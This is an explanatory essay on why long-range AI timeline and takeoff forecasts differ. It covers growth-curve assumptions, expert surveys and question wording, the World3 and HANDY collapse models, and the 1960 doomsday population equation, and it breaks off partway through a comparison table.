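# Why long-range forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff diverge

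## What a long-range AI forecast is made of

A long-range AI forecast estimates when machines will match or surpass people at some broad class of work, or how quickly they will keep improving after that. The estimates in circulation in late 2026 are decades apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, said that AI able to take over all AI research would probably arrive during 2027. In a spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert expected AI that outperforms strong professionals at desk work to arrive in 2050.

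A *timeline* is an estimate of when an event, called a *milestone*, will happen. *Takeoff* is the period between a first advanced milestone and AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is the length of that period. A forecaster can expect a long wait followed by a takeoff of months, or an early start followed by a slow takeoff. One model can produce both fast and slow takeoffs. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the research group Lifland belongs to, measures takeoff from the point when AI can do all AI research. In some of its runs superintelligence follows within months, while in others the acceleration dies out and AI advances no further until more computing hardware arrives.

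Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They concluded that forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. But they also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often predict very different dates.

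To get from data to a date, a forecaster chooses which event to predict, which variables to include, which of those variables feed back on one another, what shape of curve to assume, and what values to give the parameters (the numbers in the equations). The variables, feedbacks and curve make up the model's structure.

### An invented example

Suppose a measure of AI ability must double 7 times to reach a near target and 14 times to reach a far one. If every doubling takes 7 months, AI reaches the targets after 49 and 98 months. If every doubling takes 4 months, it reaches them after 28 and 56 months. Growth is exponential in both cases, and only the doubling time differs.

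Now let the first doubling take 4 months and each later one 10 percent less time than the one before it, so that the second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24 and so on. This is *superexponential* growth. The time needed for n doublings is

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … + 4(0.9)ⁿ⁻¹ = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which comes to about 21 months for the near target and 31 for the far one. However large n becomes, the total never passes 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit in before that date, so the equation reaches infinity at month 40. No physical quantity does that, and the equation must fail as a description of the world at some point before then.

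| Assumption | Near target | Far target | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 49 months | 98 months | 49 months |
| Every doubling takes 4 months | 28 months | 56 months | 28 months |
| First takes 4 months, each later one 10 percent less | 21 months | 31 months | 10 months |

If the near target is the first advanced milestone and the far target is ability far beyond any person's, the last column shows the length of the takeoff. Replacing the steady 4-month doubling with the shrinking one brings the timeline forward by only 7 months, but it cuts the takeoff from 28 months to 10. Two forecasters could therefore roughly agree about the near target and still disagree widely about the period after it.

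They would also have trouble settling the matter with data. At month 8, ability is 4 times its starting level on the steady 4-month curve and about 4.3 times on the shrinking curve, and few measurements of AI ability are precise enough to tell those apart. The figures are 8 and about 10 at month 12, 32 and 96 at month 20, and roughly 180 and 9,100 at month 30. A forecaster has only the early points, which fit either curve fairly well, so the choice between them has to rest largely on an argument about why growth should speed up or hold steady.

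### Where the doubling time comes from

In the example, the doubling time is *exogenous*, meaning the forecaster sets it and nothing else in the model can change it. A fuller model calculates the doubling time from the things that produce progress, so the forecast then depends on which variables the forecaster includes.

One common variable is *effective compute*, the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation, and new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has risen thirtyfold. This measure combines both kinds of progress and lets the forecaster consider how long each can last. As the AI Futures Project points out, limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment could all slow the growth of the inputs and bend the trend downwards. A model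 that only extrapolates a historical doubling time cannot account for a chip shortage, even if its builder thinks one is likely.

The published models differ greatly in what they count. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list several in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with median dates of 2052 for one anchored to the computing power of biological brains, 2064 for one about emulating a whole brain, and after the year 3000 for one based on research insights. They note that the dates are not fully comparable because some such forecasts concern AGI and others "transformative" AI, which could overturn the economy without being general.

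Feedback enters when a quantity becomes *endogenous*, meaning that the model calculates it and lets it respond to the rest of the model. Suppose AI systems help with the research that produces their successors. Better AI then shortens the next doubling, which yields better AI sooner. The 10 percent shrinkage in the example could represent this kind of loop, or it could reflect a measure of ability in which each doubling is easier than the last, whoever does the research. The AI Futures Project treats these as two separate reasons for a trend to bend upwards. They can produce the same curve, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would affect them differently. It would constrain the research loop, because faster researchers would have to wait for the same machines, but would have less effect on whether later doublings are intrinsically easier.

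Such choices can move a forecast considerably. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved about 3 to 5 years later. Its members attributed more of that shift to changes in the model, chiefly in how it represents AI speeding up AI research, than to new evidence about AI.

### Varying the numbers

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a parameter or an assumption to see how far the result moves. In the example, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the reduction is 5 percent instead, the near target moves from month 21 to month 24, the far target from month 31 to month 41, and the date when ability becomes infinite from month 40 to month 80. If it is 15 percent, the three dates are months 18, 24 and 27. At month 8, ability is 4.2, 4.3 and 4.6 times the starting level with reductions of 5, 10 and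 15 percent. Data up to that point would therefore barely constrain the reduction, which has a modest effect on the near date and a large one on the far date.

Real models have several parameters as uncertain as this one, and forecasters often vary them all together using *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a value for each parameter from a range the forecaster considers plausible, runs the model, and records the date of the milestone. It repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

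The spread of that distribution is a limited measure of how uncertain the forecast is. The ranges are often guesses. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive. The draws also explore only the model structure the forecaster has chosen. In the steady-doubling model, for example, drawing the doubling time from anywhere between 4 and 7 months puts the far target between month 56 and month 98 in every run. More runs would never produce the 31 months that the shrinking curve gives, because every run assumes steady doubling.

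Some forecasters correct for this by hand. In December 2025 the model gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding under Eli Lifland's own settings, but he moved his personal forecast to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes and omissions in the model that he could not identify. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions challenge the core assumptions of influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as happens in climate modelling.

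### One survey, two events

Forecast dates can shift by decades even when nobody builds a forecasting model. The clearest example is Grace and colleagues' October 2023 survey. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, took part. Random subsets of participants received one of two questions about when machines would outperform people at all kinds of work.

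One group of 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other group, of 774, estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, defined as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions came with instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

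The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or a complicated task in its own right, so a machine that does every task better than people ought to be able to do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore come at about the same time as such a machine, or earlier. Yet survey respondents put it 69 years later, and surveys in 2016 and 2022 also showed gaps of more than 60 years. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but the wording of the survey question rules out that reading, at least for respondents who followed the instructions.

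Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for all occupations than for all tasks, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job likely to be among the last automated. It seems plausible that people who have just thought of such a job will give a later date than people asked about "every task" in the abstract, but the survey did not test this.

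A smaller change in the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents were asked by what year they would give a milestone a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half were asked how likely it was to happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines outperforming people at every task, the first group reached a 50 percent chance 17 years out, and the second group 34 years out. Grace explains in *FAQ* that random assignment makes each group an unbiased sample of all the respondents, so differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the doubling. She advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

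Even the headline years depend on how the survey answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average crossed 50 percent. The resulting year, 2047, is therefore not the middle respondent's answer. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, instead merges the task and occupation answers into a single estimate. Its author found that other people had reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date, so the public mostly heard the earlier date.

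AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results more than 18 months later, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian financial news site, the 1,580 respondents' forecast had moved up to 2042 for every task and to 2098 for every occupation. The gap between the two dates had narrowed to 56 years but still had no agreed explanation. The survey probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, because it drew its names from venues where those companies publish less and less.

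Looser definitions of AGI lead to earlier dates, and some people think it already exists. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 percent thought it already existed and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years.

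The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a much stricter definition of AGI. The system must be on sale. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does, a middle date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

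The overall midpoint is later because of that "if." For someone with exactly the median expert's views, the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens between 2050 and 2065. The panel's date is therefore later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, even though the panel doesn't require AGI to do physical work and the survey requires machines to do every task.

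The panel differs even more from the forecasts that predict the earliest arrival. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. The panel's median expert considered a standard that is, if anything, lower, and gave a 25 percent chance that AI would meet it by 2039, assuming it does so this century. The two forecasts were made half a year apart, and the panel's version adds a price limit and a vote, but those additions seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten years.

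## Models of social collapse: The Limits to Growth and HANDY

Arguments about whether growth will hold steady, speed up or end are older than AI forecasting. In March 1972, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, a book about a computer model of the world's population and economy. In most of the runs, both grew through the twentieth century and collapsed during the twenty-first. Hayes reports in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) that the book has sold 10 million copies. Several critics reran the model or its predecessor with changes, and others rebuilt its logic in simpler equations, so the assumptions that the collapse depended on are unusually well documented.

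### Stocks, flows and delays

The method behind the model, *system dynamics*, came from Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had worked on automatic control before he turned to business management in 1956. It divides the world into stocks and flows. A *stock* is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as a population or a quantity of factory machinery. A *flow* is a rate that fills or drains a stock, as births and deaths do to a population. At each step of a simulation, the computer applies one rule to every stock:

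new level = old level + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

A *feedback loop* arises when a flow depends on the level of a stock. Some loops reinforce growth, as when a larger population has more births, which enlarge it further. Others restrain growth, as when a larger population has less food per person and the death rate rises. If the restraint acts at once, growth slows smoothly as the stock approaches its limit. If it acts after a *delay*, the stock can *overshoot*, growing past the level that its surroundings can support, and then has to fall back. Forrester used overshoot to explain why companies hire and lay off workers in waves, arguing that managers react too late, or too strongly, to changes in sales.

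In June 1970 the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople and technical experts concerned about global problems, invited Forrester to a meeting in Bern. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home. The published version, World2, had five main variables: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. A team of 17 under Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows enlarged it into World3, the model used in *The Limits to Growth*. The whole study took eighteen months, according to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976).

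World3 has about 150 equations, but only 12 update stocks and only 21 set flows. The rest carry information from one part of the model to another, and Hayes, who translated the program line by line into a modern computer language, found most of the complexity there. These equations draw on more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. They also involve choices of form that no reader of the book would notice. For example, life expectancy depends on food, health services, pollution and crowding, and the modellers multiplied the four effects together. Under multiplication, a total loss of health services would reduce life expectancy to zero, whereas under addition it would remove only the benefit of those services. World3 prevents this with a further rule that keeps life expectancy between 20 and 80 years.

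### From more capital to less output

In the book's main scenario, a feedback loop involving nonrenewable resources ends growth. World3 treats these resources as a single stock covering every ore and fossil fuel. Industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, produces output. Part of this output becomes new capital, so industry grows and uses resources faster. As the best deposits run out, each further tonne takes more capital to extract. Turner (2008), in *A comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 years of reality*, reports that the modellers assumed extraction takes 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half of the original resources are gone. Its share then climbs steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter of the resources remain.

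An example with illustrative round numbers shows why this stops growth. Suppose industry has 300 units of capital, and every 3 units not used for extraction produce 1 unit of output a year. Consumers take 43 percent of output, farming and services take 22 percent, and the remaining 35 percent becomes new industrial capital. Capital lasts 14 years on average, so about 21 units wear out each year.

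With 5 percent of capital in extraction, output is 95 units. Industry gains 33 units of new capital and loses 21, so its capital grows 3.9 percent a year. With 60 percent in extraction, output is 40 units. Industry gains 14 units and still loses 21, so its capital shrinks about 2.5 percent a year. Capital starts to shrink when extraction takes more than about 39 percent of it.

After that point, less capital produces less output, which leaves less to spend on replacing capital, while the remaining deposits keep getting poorer. Farms and health services also receive less investment. Food per person falls, the death rate rises, and population declines some time after industry does.

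In the "standard run", which keeps relationships as they were from 1900 to 1970, the collapse comes around the middle of the twenty-first century. Doubling the starting stock of resources does not prevent it, because industry grows larger and pollution eventually ruins harvests and health. A "comprehensive technology" run assumes practically unlimited resources, 75 percent recycling, pollution at a quarter of its 1970 rate, doubled crop yields and birth control for everyone. This delays the collapse until late in the century. Only a "stabilized world", which adds small families and a deliberate limit on industrial growth to the new technology, avoids any decline.

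How much *The Limits to Growth* was meant to predict is disputed, partly because it contains both caveats and firm forecasts. It cautioned that its graphs were "not exact predictions" of any variable in any year and showed only how the system tended to behave. It also never forecast that resources would run out by 2000, though many later critics alleged that it did. But *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus 1992) quotes a passage saying that, without major change in the system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The book also said that exponential growth followed by collapse was the outcome under every assumption tested so far. It therefore forecast a pattern and a deadline for the end of growth, and claimed that the pattern was robust. The critics' experiments mainly address the claim of robustness.

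### Technology that improves once, or every year

Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) reviewed *The Limits to Growth* in the *New York Times* a month after its publication and identified the assumption that later tests repeatedly examined. They pointed out that demand in the model grows exponentially, while technology can make only a fixed number of improvements. Better mining and recycling can at most double reserves, research can at most double crop yields, and pollution from each source can fall by at most three quarters. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed improvement, so in their view the result was built into the model.

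The arithmetic supports them. The MIT team's lowest estimate of resources would have lasted 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Suppose that use grows by 4 percent a year, roughly the rate in the team's own tests:

| Assumption | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| Use stays at the 1970 rate | 250 |
| Use grows 4 percent a year | 60 |
| Use grows 4 percent a year, with twice the resource | 76 |
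| Use grows 4 percent a year, with ten times the resource | 115 |
| Original resource, but rising efficiency holds growth in use to 2 percent a year | 90 |
| Original resource, but rising efficiency makes use fall by 1 percent a year | Never |

Doubling the resource postpones the limit by 16 years. An efficiency gain of 2 percentage points a year postpones it by 30 years, and a gain of 5 points a year removes it, because all future use then adds up to only 100 years' worth at the 1970 rate. The MIT team tried large variations in the amount of the resource, but the outcome depended more on whether technology improved once or kept improving, which is a choice about the model's structure.

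In *World Dynamics: A Note*, published in *Science* in August 1972, Robert Boyd added a stock for technology to World2. Technology grew over time, raised food production, and reduced pollution and resource use. He also changed the equation for births to match the optimists' expectation that richer people have fewer children. The collapse disappeared, and the simulated world settled at a high standard of living. Boyd had built the technological optimists' beliefs into the equations and obtained the future they expected, just as Forrester had obtained a Malthusian one. He did not claim that his version was correct, and he concluded that the model could not settle which view was right.

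A group at the University of Sussex reached a similar result in *Models of Doom* (1973), a critique of *The Limits to Growth*. They let resource supply and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year, in the sectors where the MIT team had allowed no continuing progress, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely. They also made a weaker objection, that starting the simulation in 1850 instead of 1900 would shift the collapse by twenty years, which suggested that its date depended on an arbitrary choice of starting year. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker relate the reply in *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (2025), which was that anyone who changes the starting year must also refit the parameters to the historical data.

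Defenders of the model have said that such critics ignored its optimistic runs. Branderhorst (2020) notes in *Update to Limits to Growth* that even very generous assumptions about innovation did not prevent a decline. This answers anyone who thought the MIT team had left technology out, but not Passell and colleagues, who had described those assumptions and objected that they were one-off. A better reply is that technology requires capital. In the original modellers' 2004 version of World3, technology improves faster than it has historically, and the comprehensive technology run no longer ends in collapse. It still ends in a moderate decline, because the new technology absorbs so much investment that too little is left for farming, health and education. Boyd's technology required no such investment. Since faster progress softened the collapse in the modellers' own runs too, the two sides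 still disagree about how quickly technology improves and how much capital it takes.

Passell and colleagues also noticed that World3 contains no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it, look for more and switch to substitutes. Finally, they accused the MIT team of dropping a hopeful scenario from Forrester's World2, in which crowding stops population growth before food, resources or pollution become critical. They wrote that crowding raises the birth rate in World3.

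### Nordhaus's two attacks

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and 2018 Nobel laureate who also devised tests for an approaching economic singularity, criticised World2 in *World Dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973). He complained that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". He also found that changing the assumptions about population, technical progress or the substitution of one input for another could dramatically change the model's behaviour.

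Forrester and two colleagues, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass, replied to Nordhaus in 1974. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the MIT work, describes the exchange in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), on the website Resilience. Nordhaus had compared data on birth rates and national income in several countries with a curve he took to be Forrester's assumption, and the two did not match. But he had drawn the curve from one equation of World2 while holding food, pollution and crowding constant, and in real countries those change with income. When Forrester's group ran the whole model, birth rates changed with income roughly as they did in the data.

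The reply rebuts that plot and weakens the charge of having no data, since Forrester had used historical figures to choose his constants, but it doesn't show that the equations were right. Nordhaus had also found that, according to one equation, doubling both blast furnaces and ore fields would quadruple the output of pig iron. Bardi answers that the other equations modify this result when the model runs as a whole. They may, but one part of a model can hide a mistake in another without correcting it, and the mistake may reappear once simulated conditions differ from those of the past.

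In 1992, when three of the original authors published a sequel, Nordhaus read their computer program, found the structure nearly unchanged, and built a small growth model to show why World3 produced a collapse. He identified four "lethal conditions", each sufficient to end growth in living standards if technology does not improve. The first is that the economy depends on a dwindling resource that nothing can replace, and the second is that it depends in the same way on a fixed amount of land. The third is that population rises whenever incomes do, until people are back at subsistence. The fourth is that every unit of output releases a fixed amount of a pollutant that builds up towards a catastrophic threshold. World3 satisfied all four. Doubling the stock of resources or the yield of farmland relaxes none of them, so Nordhaus thought the MIT team's sensitivity tests proved very little.

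He then changed two assumptions. Other inputs could now substitute for scarce resources and land, and technology could improve every year. In his model, the growth rate of output per person is

g = [h − (1 − a − k)n − ru] / (1 − k)

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth, and u is the fraction of remaining resources that the economy uses each year. The letters a, k and r are the weights of labour, capital and resources in production. Nordhaus took 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for these, with population growth of 1 percent and resource use of 0.5 percent. The combined drag from land, resources and population is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25 percent a year. If technology improves faster than that, living standards rise forever. If it improves more slowly, they fall forever. The historical rate in developed countries was between 1 and 2 percent.

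The formula also lets us separate the effects of substitution and technological progress. With substitution but no technological progress, output per person falls by about 0.3 percent a year, which leaves it 27 percent lower after a century. That is a serious decline, but far more gradual than the collapse in World3. Adding technological progress of 1 percent a year reverses the decline, and output per person is about 2.6 times higher after a century.

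Substitution is also the assumption most open to challenge. In Nordhaus's equation, the economy can keep producing with an ever smaller flow of resources if it has enough capital and labour. If each unit of output instead requires some minimum amount of a material, however much capital there is, the first lethal condition applies again. Nordhaus accepted this, writing that critics would have gone too far if they had called the pessimistic scenario impossible, that prices can signal an absolute scarcity but can't prevent it, and that only evidence about substitution and technical progress could settle the question. His small model also leaves out delays, so it can show whether growth is sustainable under given assumptions but not whether an unsustainable economy would overshoot and crash.

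### Ten percent on three parameters

Unlike Nordhaus and Boyd, who changed equations, Vermeulen and de Jongh (1976) changed only the parameters of World3, first one at a time and then in combination. They reported that changing three parameters by 10 percent each in 1975 averted the collapse of world population. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) lists the three as the capital needed per unit of industrial output, the lifetime of that capital, and the share of output that goes to consumption.

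All three govern how fast industry grows, and the earlier illustration shows why small changes to them have large effects. If each changes by 10 percent, the capital needed per unit of output rises from 3 to 3.3, the consumption share rises from 43 to 47.3 percent, and the lifetime of capital falls from 14 years to 12.6. New capital then falls from 33 units a year to 26.5, while wear rises from 21.4 units to 23.8. Growth is the small difference between these two large flows, so it drops from 3.9 percent a year to 0.9 even though each flow changes by only 10 to 20 percent. Industry now takes about 77 years to double instead of 18.

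In 2013 Graham Turner ran World3 with the critics' changes. Branderhorst reports that he confirmed the model was sensitive to them but still found overshoot and collapse. His findings and the critics' may conflict less than they seem to. Slower industrial growth delays the depletion of resources, and the simulation stops in 2100, so one analyst can see a population that has not collapsed by then while another sees an economy still heading for its peak and decline. If so, the changes delayed the collapse by decades without removing the mechanism that causes it. That would be a fair defence of World3 as a model meant to show tendencies, but it would not support a claim that growth must end within a century.

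Heath and colleagues ran World3 a million times in a Monte Carlo simulation, varying parameters more widely where the MIT team had less evidence. They used standard deviations of 15 to 20 percent for parameters based on intuition or a single source, and 5 to 10 percent for those with three or more sources. The population in 2030 spanned a range of 1.5 billion people across the middle half of the runs and 3.76 billion across the middle 90 percent. But more than 95 percent of the runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run. A few showed no sudden fall in population before 2100.

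Those runs are rare partly because the simulation drew every parameter independently. If a parameter has a standard deviation of 10 percent, it moves at least 10 percent in the helpful direction in about 16 percent of draws, but three such parameters all do so in only about 0.4 percent. In the real economy they could easily move together, since a single change, such as slower investment across the industrial world, would affect several of them at once.

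The simulation also kept the original equations in every run. Heath and colleagues point out that World3 has no separate stock of renewable resources, which makes some kind of collapse nearly certain whatever the parameters. They think simplifications like this could cause larger errors than any uncertainty in the numbers. Donella Meadows, the book's lead author, and her co-authors conceded in 2004 that the model left a lot out, but they stressed different omissions. They considered World3 far too optimistic because it has no wars, corruption or natural disasters.

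### Fifty years of data

Turner compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 scenarios and found that the world had followed the standard run much more closely than the comprehensive technology or stabilized world runs. Heath and colleagues extended the comparison to 2016. Food and industrial output per person were close to the standard run, although industrial output had begun to exceed it. Birth and death rates were both lower than in the model. These errors partly cancelled, and the real population was about 11 percent higher than the model's. The fraction of nonrenewable resources still in the ground was also well above the model's figure.

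Branderhorst, who published her results in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington, used four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model. The standard run was no longer the best match. Two scenarios fitted better, one in which the world has twice the resources and pollution causes a sharp collapse, and one in which rapid technological progress limits the damage to a moderate decline. She could not tell which of the two the world was following, because for several variables the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. In her summary for the Club of Rome, *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), she nonetheless calls the overall fit a testament to the accuracy of World3 and concludes that economic growth will probably stop within two decades.

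The fit cannot support that conclusion because, in the model, extracting resources takes the same 5 percent of capital until about half of them are gone, however large the total stock is. A world with 250 years' supply therefore has practically the same industrial output as a world with an unlimited supply until it has used half of its resources. Data from that period fit a coming collapse and continued growth equally well. Heath and colleagues note that an ordinary exponential curve would also have matched population and industrial output so far, and that only an actual collapse could begin to validate the standard run.

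It would help to examine the individual steps in the model's causal chain instead of total output. If the resource loop is operating, extraction should be absorbing a growing share of the economy's effort. Nordhaus reported that in the United States from 1973 to 1989, output per hour of work rose by 6.0 percent a year in copper mining, 4.3 percent in iron mining and 3.4 percent in coal mining, compared with 0.7 percent in non-farm business. In oil and gas it fell by 3.5 percent a year. These figures measure labour in one country, whereas World3 models capital across the whole world. But they suggest that copper, iron and coal were getting easier to extract when the theory predicted they would get harder, while oil and gas behaved more as the MIT team expected.

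The most direct test would be to measure how much of the original resource is left, but nobody knows how much there was to begin with. *Understanding Global Systems Today* (2015) fitted the model to data for 1995 to 2012 but did not assess overshoot, on the ground that accurate data on physical limits do not exist.

The model's dated forecasts have been less accurate than the general shapes of its curves. In the main scenario of the 1992 sequel, food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40 percent over the next three decades, and industrial production per person peaked around 2010. Neither decline happened on schedule. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues refitted the model, adjusting 35 of its inputs to match eight sets of data. The refitted model showed the same overshoot and collapse as the standard run, but its peaks were higher and came a few years later. One of the inputs they changed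 most was the lifetime of industrial capital, which Vermeulen and de Jongh had identified in 1976 as especially influential.

*A New Calculation of Global Trends*, an essay that checks the refitted model's curves, reports that they implied a marked slump in the world economy by 2025 at the latest, but that motor vehicle production did not fall with them. This is only weak evidence against the refitted model, since one industry does not represent all industries well. A larger problem is that each refit uses data from before the turning point, so the new peak is as untested as the one it replaces.

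### HANDY: four equations for the fall of a society

More than forty years after World2, Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay went in the opposite direction from World3's 150 equations. Their paper *Human and nature dynamics* (2014) introduced HANDY, a model with four stocks: commoners (C), elites (E), nature (N) and accumulated wealth (W). It adapts a standard biological model of predators and prey, with people as the predators and nature as the prey. In the equations below, a prime mark stands for change per year:

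C′ = (births − deaths per commoner) × C

E′ = (births − deaths per elite member) × E

N′ = γN(λ − N) − δCN

W′ = δCN − consumption by commoners and elites

Nature regrows at a speed set by γ, up to a maximum of λ. Commoners turn it into wealth at a rate set by δ, the depletion factor. Elites produce nothing, but each consumes κ times as much as a commoner. Stored wealth lets a society consume more than it produces for a while. When wealth runs low, everyone's consumption shrinks in proportion. In the paper's standard settings, people with enough to live on die at 1 percent a year, people with nothing die at 7 percent, and both classes have a birth rate of 3 percent.

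Two parameters largely determine the outcome in HANDY. Without elites, the outcome depends on the depletion factor, δ. At the best value of δ, the population levels off at the largest number that nature can support, with nature at half its maximum. At 2.5 times that value, the population overshoots and oscillates before it settles. At 4 times, it repeatedly booms and collapses, and at 5.5 times it dies out.

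In a society with elites, inequality can cause collapse even at the best rate of depletion. The population can be stable only if the death rate rises to match the birth rate of 3 percent a year, which happens among commoners when they get two thirds of what they need. Elites still get κ times as much, so if κ is 100, none of them goes hungry and their number keeps growing by 2 percent a year. Eventually they consume so much that the commoners starve. With nobody left to produce anything, the elites die out too, while nature recovers. If the elite is tiny, the collapse can take centuries to arrive, and the society appears healthy until then.

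With equal birth rates, the two classes cannot both settle at a constant size for any κ above 1. HANDY does produce stable unequal societies, but only when inequality is moderate and elites have a much lower birth rate than commoners. The collapse of unequal societies therefore results less from any estimate than from how the model's structure was designed. Nobody moves from one class to the other, elites never work or give up any of their privilege, and neither class changes its birth rate when times are bad.

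The paper attracted wide attention in March 2014, when news reports presented it as a NASA study of whether industrial civilisation would collapse. NASA replied that it had not solicited, directed or reviewed the work. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who wrote *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, objected that there was no good evidence that elite consumption had brought down ancient societies. HANDY also models only one renewable resource and leaves out fossil fuels, technical progress, trade, war and government.

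The HANDY paper describes its model as a deliberately simple one for thought experiments, and says that a society could avoid collapse by depleting nature more slowly and sharing wealth more equally. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, which shows that inequality and depletion are each sufficient for collapse under the model's rules. It is a weaker defence of the historical argument, because the paper opens with the fall of Rome, the Maya and other civilisations but does not fit the model to data from any of them.

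## Growth curves that reach infinity: world population and world output

Unlike World3 and HANDY, the population model in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) contains nothing that eventually stops growth. The paper, by three members of the University of Illinois electrical engineering department, fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and extended it until it reached infinity, on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Other forecasters have since fitted the same kind of curve to world output and AI benchmarks, so the reasons it fitted the population estimates so well, and the way it failed, are relevant to their forecasts too.

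### The equation of 1960

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions against nature. A larger population might then produce better technology, which would let it grow faster still. They therefore made the growth rate rise with the population, N:

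N′ = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The prime mark again stands for change per year, and a₀ and k are constants. The solution is a curve that reaches infinity at a date t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the three constants that fitted best. K was 179 billion, k was 0.99, and t₀ was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical error was about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, the population in any year is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀. The .87 corresponds to 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

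The infinity follows from the exponent. Write the general equation as

x′ = c × x^(1 + b)

so that the growth rate, x′/x, is c × x^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. Suppose instead that b is 1, and that x starts at 1 and grows by 1 percent a year. Then 1/x falls by exactly 0.01 each year, from 1 at the start to 0 after 100 years, and x is infinite when 1/x is zero. On the way, x reaches 2 in year 50, 4 in year 75 and 8 halfway through year 88, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

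For any b above zero, the time left is

1 / (b × current growth rate)

With b at 0.1 and growth at 1 percent, for example, the time to infinity is 1,000 years. A smaller b postpones the infinity but doesn't prevent it. In the invented example at the start, where each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, b was about 0.15, and in the 1960 equation it is 1.01.

### How the population curve failed

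The table compares the equation with population milestones from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) and the United Nations projection for mid-2026 reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population | Yearly growth the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion | 1.0 percent |
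| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion | 1.9 percent |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5 percent |
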